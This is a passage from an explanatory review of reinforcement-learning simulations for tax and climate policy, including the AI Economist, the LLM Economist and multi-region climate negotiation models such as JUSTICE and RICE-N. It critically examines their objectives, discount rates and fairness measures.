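The first factor is 1 when all $N$ workers have the same number of coins and 0 when one worker has them all. The second is the total number of coins. In the hypothetical example below, a tax makes the most skilled worker build less.

| | Coins held by the four workers | Total | Gini | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
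| No tax | 10, 20, 30, 140 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 66.7 |
| With tax | 25, 30, 35, 70 | 160 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 113.3 |

The economy shrinks by a fifth and the score rises by 70%. A little algebra explains why. With four workers, listed from poorest to richest, the formula is the same as

$$W=2C_{(1)}+\tfrac{4}{3}C_{(2)}+\tfrac{2}{3}C_{(3)}+0\times C_{(4)}.$$

Equality times productivity is a generalised Gini function of the workers' coins in which the richest worker has a weight of zero, however many workers there are. One more coin for that worker raises productivity and lowers equality, and the two effects on the product cancel exactly. The richest worker's output therefore matters only through the tax it yields and the materials that worker buys from others, even though the product sounds like an even balance between the two goals.

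This score doesn't include effort, which the first objective subtracts. If the poorest of the four worked through the night to earn one more coin, the score would still rise by 2.

### Why the workers start first

Two-level learning easily goes wrong if the workers and the planner start learning from scratch at the same time. Most actions take effort and few earn coins, so an untrained worker who also faces high taxes may learn to do nothing. Income is then zero whatever tax rates the planner chooses, so the planner learns nothing useful.

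Zheng and colleagues therefore split the training into two phases. For the first 50 million steps, the workers paid no tax, and the penalty for effort rose gradually. The second phase introduced taxes and lasted a billion steps. The team slowly raised a cap on the tax rates and added a term to the planner's objective that kept its early choices close to random, so the workers experienced a wide range of tax schedules before the planner began to favour any of them. The planner failed to improve when it started optimising too early, partly because the workers' mistakes distorted its reward.

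All the workers share one neural network, but they behave differently because it receives each worker's skill, surroundings and holdings as inputs. Rawat estimates that the full experiments require several thousand hours of computing on graphics processors, for economies with at most ten workers.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Zheng and colleagues began with a case that had a known answer, an economy in which 100 workers each chose their hours once and did not trade. The learned tax rates closely matched Saez's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. This was a useful check on the method because the planner had no knowledge of economic theory.

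In the full economy with four workers, the learned schedule beat Saez's by more than 8% on weighted utility and by more than 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains fell to 2% and 8.6%, but two population sizes are too few to show what would happen with more workers.

With four workers, the learned schedule had an unusual shape, with the highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest in the brackets on either side. Compared with the other schedules, it transferred 46% more wealth from the most skilled worker to the rest, and the low-skilled workers earned 9% more from trading.

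High earners in the simulation also learned to pay less tax by shifting income between years. Suppose a schedule takes 50% of the first 100 coins earned each year and 10% of anything above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while someone who earns all 200 in one year pays 60. High earners didn't shift income under a simplified version of the 2018 United States schedule, whose rates rise with income, so bunching income into one year would have increased their tax. The learned schedule lost some revenue to shifting, but still collected the most overall.

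Part of the gain over Saez comes from trade between the workers. The usual way to estimate elasticity is to compare total income under different tax rates, which gave about 0.87. But when the team tried many values in Saez's formula and ran the economy under each, welfare was highest with an elasticity of about 3. For a flat tax meant only to raise revenue, the formula gives a rate of 53% at 0.87 and 25% at 3.

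Zheng and colleagues trace much of the mismatch to the assumption in Saez's formula that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect another's income. A higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins directly affects only the most skilled worker. But that worker then buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less, even though their incomes are far below the bracket. A higher elasticity probably works better because it lowers the rates, which partly makes up for the effect the formula omits.

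The team used the better value, 3, in its comparisons. This gave Saez's formula an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because a real government can't rerun its economy under a dozen tax schedules and keep the best one. But the formula was also at a disadvantage, because it was used outside the one-step setting Saez designed it for.

### How the objective reordered the existing taxes

The experiments compared two tax schedules that involved no learned planner, Saez's and the simplified American one. Saez's schedule did better on weighted utility in every setting, but the American schedule often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers.

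The reversal partly results from how the team built the comparison. Saez's formula needs welfare weights, and the team used weights of 1 divided by income, which suit the first objective. For the second objective, they retuned the elasticity but kept the same weights. The formula was therefore judged on an objective that its weights didn't match, which may also help explain why the learned planner's lead was larger on that objective.

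The planner learned similar tax schedules for the two objectives with four workers, but different ones with ten. With ten workers, tax rates were lower overall when the planner maximised equality times productivity.

### Whether learning workers answer the Lucas critique

Zheng and colleagues state that their framework avoids the Lucas critique because the workers adapt along with the taxes. They have a good case against older simulations, many of which gave people rules of behaviour that stayed the same however the government changed the tax. The workers in their framework learned to cut their hours, shift income between years and change their prices without being given rules for doing so.

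But the simulated taxpayers could adapt only through the 50 actions available in the simulation. They could not hide income, move abroad, train for a better job, start a firm or vote the planner out. A real tax on high incomes might fail for any of these reasons, and the simulation could not show it. Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), who present *ADAGE*, a general framework for two-level simulations, claim more modestly that adaptive behaviour "helps mitigate" the critique.

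A deeper problem is that the simulated workers may not respond to a different tax system as Americans would. The team tuned the cost of effort, the value of extra coins and the spread of skills until incomes under the American schedule roughly matched actual incomes from 2018. This shows only that the workers resemble Americans under that schedule.

The worker from the first table earns 90 coins under a 10% tax. A second worker, who works nine hours a day whatever the tax, also earns 90. Under a 50% tax, the first earns 50 coins and the second still earns 90. A researcher who only has data from a year with the 10% tax can't tell the two apart, and needs evidence from a time when taxes changed. Economists need the same evidence to estimate elasticity, so researchers still need it when they use learning workers.

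Another gap is that the reported results come from the end of training, after the workers have had about a billion steps to adjust. Real taxpayers would spend the first years of a new tax schedule misunderstanding it, and some governments would lose an election before taxpayers had adjusted.

Zheng and colleagues write that their conclusions are not meant for the real world, because the simulated economy is small and not grounded in real data. They also say they can't explain the learned schedules intuitively, and suggest that keeping taxes simple may mean accepting some loss of welfare. A government that adopted such a schedule would probably need to explain why someone earning 100 coins faces a higher marginal rate than someone earning 300, and a better score in the simulation would be a poor explanation.

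Lastly, they warn that someone could use a future, larger version to design taxes that increase inequality, then present the result as the neutral finding of an AI system. Leaving some communities out of the data could also bias the tax schedule unintentionally. They recommend open code and full transparency. Open code would help, but an outsider would still have to notice details such as the zero weight on the richest worker, which isn't obvious from the formula.

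### Larger economies and rival governments

*TaxAI* (2023) addresses the size of the economy by simulating up to 10,000 households, and it uses real data to set its parameters. It builds on the Bewley–Aiyagari model, a standard economic model in which households save to protect themselves against unpredictable incomes. Rawat reports that all seven learning methods tested did better on welfare measures than two conventional methods, and that households again learned to avoid tax.

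Evans and colleagues tested their own framework in an economy based on *TaxAI*. Under the learned taxes, households worked less, earned higher wages, consumed more and saved less, and total welfare was higher than with no tax. However, having no tax is a weak baseline, since almost any sensible redistribution might improve on it.

Rawat also describes a 2025 successor by Mi and colleagues, which handles 1,000 households by having each respond to the population's overall behaviour instead of to every other household. Output per person was four times as high under the learned taxes as under Saez's formula, and nineteen times as high as under the 2022 American schedule. A change in income tax is unlikely to make a real country nineteen times richer, so the second figure probably reflects how badly the simulated economy runs under the American schedule more than it reflects the schedule itself.

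Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) returned to the small economy of wood and stone in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*. Their planner estimates each worker's hidden skill from past behaviour and learns to predict how workers will respond to a tax. In the four-worker economy, it achieved more equality than an ordinary learned planner, with similar productivity. The method's theory assumes that a worker with a given skill always responds to a given tax in the same way. But a worker who realised that the planner was estimating skill would have a reason to hide their own, for example by building fewer houses early on.

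Each of these economies has one government. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) models several groups, each with its own government, that compete for capital. Capital can cross borders in response to taxes, which it could not do in the AI Economist. At full mobility, a group loses capital in proportion to how far its capital tax exceeds the average. If two groups charge 30% and 10%, the average is 20%, and the first loses a tenth of its capital in that period.

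The training again introduces difficulties one at a time. Governments change their taxes less often than households make decisions. Capital starts almost immobile and becomes fully mobile only after 1,000 training runs. Each government maximises the logarithm of output multiplied by an equality term.

With two groups, the new method produced 4.1% higher output and 5% lower income inequality than a standard method in which every agent learns independently. But households consumed 4.8% less, which the governments' objective doesn't measure. With five groups, the new method produced the lowest inequality and the highest consumption of the four methods tested, but also the lowest output, about 8% below the best.

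### Taxpayers played by language models

The simulated workers described so far care only about coins and effort. Real taxpayers also have opinions about whether a tax is fair and whether the government spends the money well. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to include such opinions by having a language model play each of 100 workers.

Each worker has a short biography and a skill level drawn from American census data. One worker is a 32-year-old founder of a technology company who feels that higher taxes punish success. Another is a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. At each step, the model is given the worker's biography, income and recent history, and sets the worker's weekly hours, from 0 to 100.

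A language model also plays the planner. It can change each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points once per tax year. The system adds the results of earlier tax schedules to the model's instructions, and the model uses them to choose the next schedule. This method, called *in-context reinforcement learning*, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The planner reached 85% of the estimated optimum when prompted both to explore and to settle on what had worked, and 63% without the second prompt.

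The workers again needed time to adapt. The planner reached 62% of the optimum with tax years of eight steps and 90% with years of 128 steps. Doubling the year to 256 steps brought no further gain.

The main comparison used the seven American tax brackets. Welfare was 93% higher under the language model's schedule than under the 2024 American rates, and 114% higher under a tuned "Saez" schedule. The tuned Saez schedule scored higher than the planner in both of the detailed comparisons that Karten and colleagues report, although they write in their abstract that their planner improves on Saez solutions.

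The name "Saez" is also a little misleading here, because the team couldn't estimate a single elasticity for these workers. Instead, it started from the language model's own schedule, tried changes around it and kept the best. A search like this should never finish much below its starting point, so the gap between 93% and 114% shows that the planner stopped before reaching the best nearby schedule. The gap is not evidence that economic theory beat the language model, or that theory could have found the better schedule alone.

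The sizes of both gains also need careful interpretation, because a worker's utility includes a penalty for being dissatisfied with the tax. The language model's output determines whether the worker counts as satisfied. The team set the penalty so that a tax one bracket away from what a worker wants halves that worker's utility, which means that satisfying the worker would double it with no change in income or hours. For the one worker whose utility the team traces over time, the final schedule removed nearly the whole penalty. Much of the 93% could therefore come from the model's satisfaction ratings.

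These workers can object to a tax for reasons other than its cost, and they differ in ways that a single utility formula can't represent. Teachers stayed satisfied over a wide range of working hours, while entrepreneurs became dissatisfied above about 50 hours a week, when extra work pushed them into higher brackets. The workers also explain their choices in words, but these explanations don't prove what produced the choices.

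The simulated workers can also elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third had about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner. Karten and colleagues suggest that voting weakens the Lucas critique, because the rules can change with the economy. But the critique is about whether the model correctly predicts people's responses, and letting the simulated people vote doesn't test that.

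There is little evidence that these simulated workers resemble real ones. Their distribution of skills closely fits the 2023 census data, and their behaviour stabilises after a tax change, but neither fact shows that a real teacher or entrepreneur would change their hours by the same amount. The team drew characteristics such as age and occupation separately, so the population only roughly reflects how these are correlated in real life. The language model that simulates the workers also wrote their biographies, and it may be reproducing popular ideas about entrepreneurs and teachers instead of predicting what they do.

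A stronger test would use a past tax reform. Researchers could give the simulated workers the old schedule, switch to the new one, and compare the changes in their hours and incomes with those that followed the real reform. The reform would have to be absent from the model's training data, which is hard to ensure for well-known cases.

### Prices that protect fish stocks

A tax planner can correct a bad schedule the following year, but a fishery regulator may not be able to reverse a mistake. In *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to set fish prices while simulated fishers learned how hard to fish. A government could implement such prices by taxing or subsidising the difference from the market price.

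The stock regrows after each catch, but slowly when few fish are left. In the model, if an unfished stock settles at 100 and the growth rate is 1, leaving 50 fish gives 82 in the next period, while leaving 5 gives 13. Each fisher keeps the income from their own catch but shares the resulting loss of future fish with everyone else.

Competition between fishers usually causes overfishing, but Danassis and colleagues prove that market prices can cause it even without rivals. In a market where buyers spend their whole budgets, prices rise with those budgets. If today's budgets are large enough compared with future ones, a single owner of the whole fleet would maximise profit by fishing as hard as possible in every period, which can exhaust the stock.

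The learned prices preserved scarce fish stocks significantly better than market prices did, and did about as well on the other objectives, including fairness and the welfare of buyers and sellers. The designer can change the weight of each objective, so the same system could also favour cheap fish today over having fish left in ten years.

Each fisher learns its own response to the prices, without the shared network that the AI Economist's workers use. The buyers don't learn. They appear only once or consider only the current round, so they never stock up before a price rise or wait for a cheaper season. If real buyers did either, the learned prices might protect fewer fish than they do in the simulation.

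## Training climate policies for regions with different interests

No authority can force a country to cut its emissions the way a government can force people to pay a tax. Each country pays for its own cuts while the whole world benefits, so each has a reason to leave the cuts to others. Gazzotti (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Approach for Climate Change Negotiations*, adds that climate change affects countries in very different ways and that inequality between regions makes negotiation even harder.

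Researchers use *integrated assessment models*, which combine a simplified economy with a simplified climate, to compare paths of emission cuts. The United Nations lists 29 of these models on its website, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change draws on their results.

### From output to warming and back

The best-known family of these models began in 1992 with William Nordhaus's DICE, which treats the world as a single economy. RICE divides the world into 12 regions, and its descendant RICE50+ into 57. JUSTICE, the model that Biswas and colleagues built, takes its economic equations from RICE50+. Every year it goes through these steps for each region:

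1. **Output.** Capital, labour and technology determine how much the region produces.
2. **Emissions.** The model multiplies output by the carbon released per dollar, removes the share that the region has chosen to cut, and adds emissions from farming and forestry.
3. **Temperature.** A climate model called FAIR adds up all the regions' emissions and calculates global warming. A statistical formula then estimates the warming in each region.
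4. **Damage.** Warming destroys a fraction of the region's output.
5. **Cost of cuts.** The region pays for the emissions it avoids.
6. **Investment.** The region saves part of what is left, which becomes capital for the following year, and consumes the rest.

Suppose a region produces $10 trillion worth of goods and would emit 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide without any cuts. It spends $0.1 trillion to halve those emissions and loses 2% of its output, or $0.2 trillion, to climate damage. Its net output is 10 − 0.1 − 0.2 = $9.7 trillion. If it saves a fifth of that, it invests about $1.9 trillion and consumes about $7.8 trillion.

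The cost of cuts rises faster than the cuts themselves. In JUSTICE it is proportional to

$$\frac{a}{2}\mu^2+\frac{b}{5}\mu^5,$$

where μ is the share of emissions cut and $a$ and $b$ depend on the region and year. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, cutting everything costs 5.3 times as much as cutting half.

In the traditional approach, a solver searches for the whole path of emissions cuts that maximises a welfare function. Reinforcement learning replaces the solver but keeps the model's equations. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis*, explain that the researcher only has to define a set of actions and get access to the model's outputs, because the model's existing objective can serve as the reward. Instead of a fixed schedule, training produces a rule that responds to each year's conditions, and each region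 can have its own rule.

Learning is more flexible, but Rawat points out that a learned solution to RICE has no certificate of optimality and depends on the random seed, unlike the classical solution. Better learning also can't correct omissions in the model. If the equations leave out a tipping point, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, the learned policy won't account for it.

### How a world total can hide who pays

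Suppose a rich region produces 60 trillion dollars a year and a poor one 10 trillion. The world needs one more round of emission cuts, which would cost 1 trillion in the rich region or 0.9 trillion in the poor one, with the same effect on warming.

| | Rich region | Poor region | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich region cuts | 59 | 10 | 69 |
| Poor region cuts | 60 | 9.1 | 69.1 |

A system that maximises world output will make the cuts in the poor region, which loses 9% of its income. The rich region would have lost less than 2%.

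Both regions could be better off if the rich one paid the poor one 0.95 trillion to make the cuts. The rich region would then have 59.05 trillion and the poor one 10.05 trillion, each more than if the rich region had made the cuts itself. But world output is 69.1 trillion with or without the payment, so a reward based on world output gives no incentive to arrange it. JUSTICE doesn't model payments between regions.

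A different welfare function can reverse the choice. Suppose the rich region has 1 billion people and the poor one 4 billion, and each person's welfare is the logarithm of their income, so an extra dollar matters more to a poor person. Cuts in the poor region then reduce total welfare about 22 times as much as cuts in the rich one.

Economists who build regional models often cancel this effect with *Negishi weights*, which count a rich region's welfare more heavily, by just enough that moving a dollar from rich to poor brings no gain. They do this to stop the model from recommending huge transfers that no government would accept. But the weights also stop the model from assigning poor regions smaller emissions cuts because they are poor.

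### One agent for the whole world

The simplest way to apply reinforcement learning is to let one agent choose for everyone. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, a 2023 study, did this in a model with only three variables: excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, and knowledge of renewable energy.

Each year the agent can do nothing, halve economic growth from 3% to 1.5%, halve the cost of renewable energy relative to fossil fuels, or do both. The model starts close to two limits, with 240 billion tonnes of excess carbon against a maximum of 345, and 70 trillion dollars of economic output against a minimum of 40. If the agent does nothing, the world moves towards a stagnant economy that runs entirely on fossil fuels. The alternative is a state with no excess carbon and unlimited growth, which shows how stylised the model is. The study describes its environment as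 simplistic and the implications of its results as modest.

A single agent has no other regions to bargain with and none that could free-ride on its efforts, so the policies it learns are those a world government could carry out.

### Twelve regions with one shared reward

Biswas and colleagues divide the world among 12 agents, each responsible for a region such as India, Europe or Africa. Every year from 2015 to 2300, each agent chooses what share of its region's emissions to cut and what share of its output to save, in steps of ten percentage points. It observes its region's economy, the global temperature and the cuts that every region made the year before.

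All 12 agents receive the same two rewards, the inverse of global warming and total world output:

$$\mathbf r_t=\left(\frac{1}{T_t},\ \sum_{n=1}^{12}Y^{\text{net}}_{n,t}\right)$$

Here $T_t$ is warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius. Taking the inverse makes less warming score higher, but it also gives more weight to temperature changes when warming is low. Cooling the world from 2°C to 1.5°C raises the first reward by 0.167, while cooling it from 4°C to 3.5°C raises it by only 0.036. In most accounts of climate damage, though, each additional half degree does more harm than the last. The second reward partly offsets this, because climate damage lowers output.

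The team drew 100 pairs of weights for the two rewards and trained the agents on each weighted sum. This search could have missed compromises that are not optimal under any weights. The team repeated the search with ten random seeds and kept the 22 learned policies that no other policy dominated. It examined three of them alongside the solution from RICE50+, which maximises a single welfare function.

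| | World output | Warming | Inequality of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Highest | Highest of the three | Higher than Compromise |
| Compromise | Slightly below RICE50+ at first, far above it later | Above 2°C by the late 2100s, about 3.5°C by 2300 | Lowest on average |
| Climate | Lowest at first, close to RICE50+ later | Lowest of the three | Tends to be highest of the three |
| RICE50+ | Middling | Well below Compromise in the long run | Rises to about 0.5 by 2100 |

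The last column uses the Gini coefficient of the regions' emissions. All three learned policies cut emissions quickly in the early years, while cuts under RICE50+ don't peak until around 2150. Biswas and colleagues connect this to the old criticism that such models undervalue early action.

They also report that Compromise has slightly higher total output and a slightly lower average temperature than RICE50+, even though RICE50+ ends up much cooler in the table. This is possible because the average covers all 285 years, so cooler early decades can offset hotter later ones. People living through the hotter decades would probably not see the lower average as an improvement.

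The comparison also mixes two climate models. Warming under Compromise comes from FAIR, and warming under RICE50+ from that model's own, simpler climate equations. Biswas and colleagues respond that simple climate equations tend to underestimate future warming and that FAIR agrees better with detailed climate models. That is a good reason to use FAIR, but the difference in warming is harder to interpret because it reflects both the climate equations and the decisions. Running the RICE50+ emissions through FAIR would have separated the two effects.

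Another problem is that the second reward counts everything a region produces, including what it saves. Saving more never lowers output in the same year, so an agent could raise its reward by saving nearly everything and leaving people almost nothing to live on. The paper lists savings among the agents' choices, but its appendix takes savings rates from historical data, so it is unclear whether the agents could choose how much to save. A reward based on consumption would remove the problem.

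### What the emissions score shows about equity

Biswas and colleagues asked whether using several objectives and several agents would affect equity even though the reward doesn't include it. The learned policies had different inequality scores, and Compromise scored better than RICE50+. But nothing in the training favoured an equal result, so another random seed or a small change to the model could produce a less equal one with the same reward.

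The score is also a poor measure of fairness. It compares regions' total emissions without adjusting for population, so India and Japan would count as perfectly equal if they emitted the same amount, although India has more than ten times as many people. The score is also the same whether a region emits little because it is poor, because it has paid for deep cuts, or because it switched to clean energy long ago.

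The Gini coefficient depends only on proportions. Two regions that emit 1 and 3 billion tonnes have a coefficient of 0.25, and so do two regions that emit 0.1 and 0.3 billion. This matters most for the Climate policy, because under deep cuts a high coefficient may reflect how regions divide the small amount of emissions left. Biswas and colleagues suggest that inequality is higher under Climate because developing countries may have to limit their emissions despite needing to grow. That may be right, but regional income, damage and the cost of cuts would be better evidence than the coefficient, and JUSTICE already calculates all three.

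The shared reward matters more than the choice of score, because agents that share a reward have no separate interests. If expensive cuts by Africa raise the world total, the agent for Africa will learn to make them.

Biswas and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that fair policy design needs separate equity objectives, based on results such as regional damage and the cost of cutting emissions, and smaller regions so that averages don't hide what happens to small nations. They concede that real countries would put their own interests first, and say the code can easily give each region its own reward. They used weighted sums because they knew of no other algorithm that suited their combination of agents, objectives and actions.

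They also describe the early cuts as infeasible, because the simulation starts them in 2015 and ignores politics and the time it takes to replace power stations and factories. They make no policy recommendations and present the results as a range of alternatives for negotiators to discuss. The study shows that the choice of objective changes the recommended path, but its evidence that the Compromise path would be fairer to poor countries is weak.

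### When regions want different things

Suppose that cutting a certain amount of carbon costs one region 50 billion dollars and prevents 120 billion in damage, spread evenly over 12 regions. The world gains a net 70 billion, but the region that paid gets back only 10 billion. Its agent will therefore cut the carbon if all regions share a reward, but not if its reward is the region's own income.

*Crafting desirable climate trajectories with reinforcement learning explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) tests what happens when goals differ. It divides the small three-variable model into regions that share one atmosphere but have their own output and renewable knowledge. Each region learns independently and observes only the shared carbon level and its own economy.

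In the cooperative runs, every region aimed to stay as far as possible from the limits on carbon and output. In other runs, some regions had a different goal. The table shows how often the world reached the sustainable state.

| Regions | Goals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay away from both limits | 88% |
| 6, identical starts | Same | 91% |
| 8, identical starts | Same | 90% |
| 6, different starts | Same | 93% |
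| 8, different starts | Same | 94% |
| 2, different starts | One stays away from both limits, one maximises its own output | 7% |

The larger groups trained for two and a half to five times as long as the single agent, so their slightly higher scores aren't evidence that adding regions helps. The large fall comes from changing one region's goal. When the second region tried to maximise carbon, which the researchers included as an extreme case, the first region failed whatever it did. With three regions, two that tried to avoid the limits sometimes succeeded alongside one that maximised output, but much less often than when all three had the same goal.

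The region that maximised output consistently chose to make renewables cheaper, because carbon damages output. In these runs it took only that action, whereas regions that shared the cautious goal tended to slow growth as well at first.

Regions with the same goal can still come into conflict. In another test, both regions had the cautious goal, but climate damage hurt one economy only a quarter as much as the other. The less affected region learned to behave much like one whose only goal was output. It earned more, and the world reached the sustainable state less often. Big polluters that suffer little from warming may be in a similar position.

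The 7% could reflect the incentives, the learning method, or both. Each region treats the others as part of its surroundings, which keep changing as the others learn. Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest methods that predict other agents' behaviour or deliberately influence it, but these need more computing power as the number of agents grows. Until someone tries them here, we can't conclude from a failed run that cooperation was impossible.

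The measure of success also adds up the regions' output, so a world in which one region has nearly all of it can still count as sustainable.

### Negotiating before acting

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) builds RICE-N from RICE, giving regions separate interests and a way to negotiate. In each five-year step, the regions first negotiate under one of two protocols. Each region then chooses its savings, emission cuts, imports and tariffs, and receives a reward that depends on its consumption per person.

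In *Bilateral Negotiation*, each region sends every other region an offer that promises one cut and requests another, which the recipient accepts or rejects. A region that accepts several deals must make the largest cut it has agreed to, so if one deal commits it to 20% and another to 40%, it must cut by 40%.

In *AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level*, Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023) describe the *Basic Club*, which they designed for a competition. A region proposes a rate of emissions cuts, and the regions that accept form a club with that rate as their minimum. Members charge tariffs on imports from regions that cut less. In one example, a club at level 9 charges a member of a level-7 club a tariff of at least 3, while a club at level 6 can charge a member of a level-8 club at most 2. Regions can therefore reduce the tariffs they face by cutting more.

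In that competition, warming reached 4.43°C by 2100 without negotiation and 2.09°C with the Basic Club, according to *AI For Global Climate Cooperation 2023 Competition Proceedings* (2023). Compared with no negotiation, both protocols in the 2025 study reduced warming significantly and spread the cost of cuts more evenly, with a small drop in production.

Spreading costs more evenly may still be unfair to poor regions, which have less to spare. Rawat reports the researchers' warning that a uniform border tariff can act as a carbon tax on developing regions unless richer ones share money or technology. A poor region must either make deep emissions cuts it can't afford or pay the tariff on its exports. The tariff is uniform partly because the designers wanted to comply with World Trade Organization rules against discriminating between trading partners.

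The protocols also leave out much of the problem of enforcing agreements. Wozny and colleagues explain that an agreement restricts what a region can do in the next step of the simulation. Unlike a real government, a region that has promised a 40% cut can't then cut only 10%.

In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, also from the competition, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) let countries make conditional promises, such as "we will cut this much if the others cut at least that much". For a simple three-player game, they could calculate by hand which agreements were stable, meaning that no group of players would gain by leaving together, and compare the learning agents' behaviour with that answer. The agents did significantly better with conditional promises than without negotiation, but they didn't settle on a stable agreement. Sometimes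 they cut more than was worthwhile, because they were still trying random actions.

Heitzig and colleagues suspect that the competition's learning algorithm was too weak. If so, simulations of this kind could also underrate a good protocol because agents fail to learn how to use it. RICE-N has many more choices than the three-player game, and nobody can work out its answer by hand. Rawat notes that its researchers avoid saying what kind of equilibrium their agents reach.

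### What happens when regions can break promises

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) adds negotiation to a simulator, lets regions break their commitments, and varies the penalty for doing so. The simulator, from *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues, 2025), is built around a neural network that imitates a more detailed climate model.

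Each year from 2016 to 2085, four identical regions exchange offers, accept or reject them, and then choose how much effort to put into clean energy, methane and land use. They can also spend money on protection against climate damage. The agreements cover only methane. Each region's reward is the negative of its own costs from climate damage, emissions cuts and protection, so totals closer to zero are better.

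The team first measured how much a region gained by making less effort than the others. When all four regions made the same fixed effort, each scored −21.78. When one reduced its effort, its score rose by 0.09 to −21.69, and the other three regions' scores each fell by 0.09 to −21.87, a combined loss of 0.27.

The next table gives the results for different penalties, with the range over three training runs. The totals leave out the penalties. An average promise of 1 would mean full effort on methane.

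| Penalty | Total for four regions | Peak warming | Average accepted promise per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54–1.56°C | – |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47–1.48°C | 0.11–0.68 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47°C | 0.19–0.83 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47–1.48°C | 0–0.32 |

Without a penalty, the regions did worse than under equal fixed effort, which scored −87.12 in total. A low penalty improved the result even though regions still broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments. With a medium penalty, they broke none. With a high penalty, regions kept their commitments but made much smaller ones, and some accepted none.

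Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that strong enforcement discourages ambition. The accepted promises support this, since they were smaller under the high penalty than under the medium one. But peak warming hardly changed between the two, though at least one run became more expensive. Each setting had three runs and the totals overlapped, so the evidence that a high penalty does harm is weaker than the evidence that any penalty helps.

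The researchers present the study as a proof of concept and draw only qualitative conclusions. The study's regions are identical, which makes cheating easy to detect but leaves out the differences in income, climate damage and bargaining power that dominate real talks. Real agreements also work differently. The Paris Agreement has no central penalties and relies on countries to report their progress and care about their reputation.

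A government that wants advice for its own negotiators controls only one region, so it would need another training setup. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz suggest training agents to imitate the other countries' past behaviour, then letting one agent learn the best response to them. The quality of the advice would depend on how well past behaviour predicts what those countries do next.

### Value choices inside the equations

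Researchers make some of the most important decisions about whose interests count before any training, when they choose the model's equations. One of these is the *damage function*, which converts warming into lost output. JUSTICE uses estimates based on observations from more than 1,500 regions in 77 countries, but those observations come from a cooler world than the one the model has to predict. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues instead make damage proportional to the fourth power of warming, so twice the warming does 16 times the damage.

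Measuring damage as lost output also gives poor places little weight. A region that loses a tenth of its $1 trillion output adds $0.1 trillion to the world's damage, half as much as a region that loses a hundredth of its $20 trillion output. Deaths and extinctions count only as far as they reduce output, unless the designer includes them as separate objectives.

Another choice is how much to discount the future. At an annual rate $r$, damage $D$ that occurs in $t$ years has a present value of

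$$\frac{D}{(1+r)^t}.$$

For damage of 100, this gives:

| Damage occurs in | At 1% a year | At 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 78 | 38 |
| 100 years | 37 | 2 |
| 285 years | 6 | 0.001 |

A government that uses a discount rate of 1% should spend up to 37 today to prevent damage of 100 a century from now, but no more than 2 if it uses 4%. Because most of the harm from today's emissions lies decades or centuries ahead, the choice of rate can affect the results more than almost anything else in the model.

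Economists usually justify the rate with two separate arguments, which they combine as

$$r=\rho+\eta g.$$

The first term, ρ, is the *pure rate of time preference*, which discounts people's welfare simply because they live later. The second term reflects growth. If incomes grow at a rate $g$, people in the future will be richer, and losing a dollar will hurt them less, to a degree set by η. With growth of 1.5%, η of 2 and ρ of 1%, the two terms add up to 4%. With growth of 1%, η of 1 and ρ of zero, they add up to 1%.

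The growth argument is fairly easy to accept if people will be richer, but those hurt most by climate change may not be. The pure rate is harder to defend. The economist Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1% in his 2006 review for the British government, mainly to allow for the chance that humanity might not survive. Nordhaus used 1.5% and argued that a model should match the rates people reveal when they save and invest. Welfare a century from now keeps 90% of its weight at Stern's rate and 23% at Nordhaus's.

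In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ sets the discount rate. A rate of 4% corresponds to a γ of about 0.96, and 1% to about 0.99. If the reward is people's welfare, which already accounts for a dollar mattering less to someone rich, γ should reflect only the pure rate. If the reward is money, as with world output in JUSTICE, γ has to reflect growth too. JUSTICE applies one γ to both of its objectives, so it discounts future temperatures at the same rate as future dollars, although the growth argument doesn't obviously apply to temperatures.

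The discount factor γ affects how much later generations count, but engineers often choose it for other reasons. Rudd-Jones and colleagues added discounting because, without it, a cautious region facing one that maximised carbon could collect more reward by delaying the other region's damage than by reaching the sustainable state.

The length of the simulation has a similar effect. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues end their simulation in 2085 and add 15 years of expected damage, so harm to anyone after 2100 does not affect the reward. JUSTICE runs to 2300.

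JUSTICE takes future populations from published projections, so the agents' actions don't affect how many people will live. Real climate decisions could change that number, and someone would then have to judge whether a larger population with lower incomes is better or worse than a smaller, richer one. No discount rate answers that question. Using world output as the measure avoids it, because a trillion dollars counts the same whether seven billion people share it or ten billion.

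Future residents have no agent of their own in RICE-N either. The agent that accepts or rejects a deal for India represents everyone who will live there during the simulation, but the discount factor γ limits how much the welfare of people born later counts in its decision.

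## Testing a learned policy before it is used

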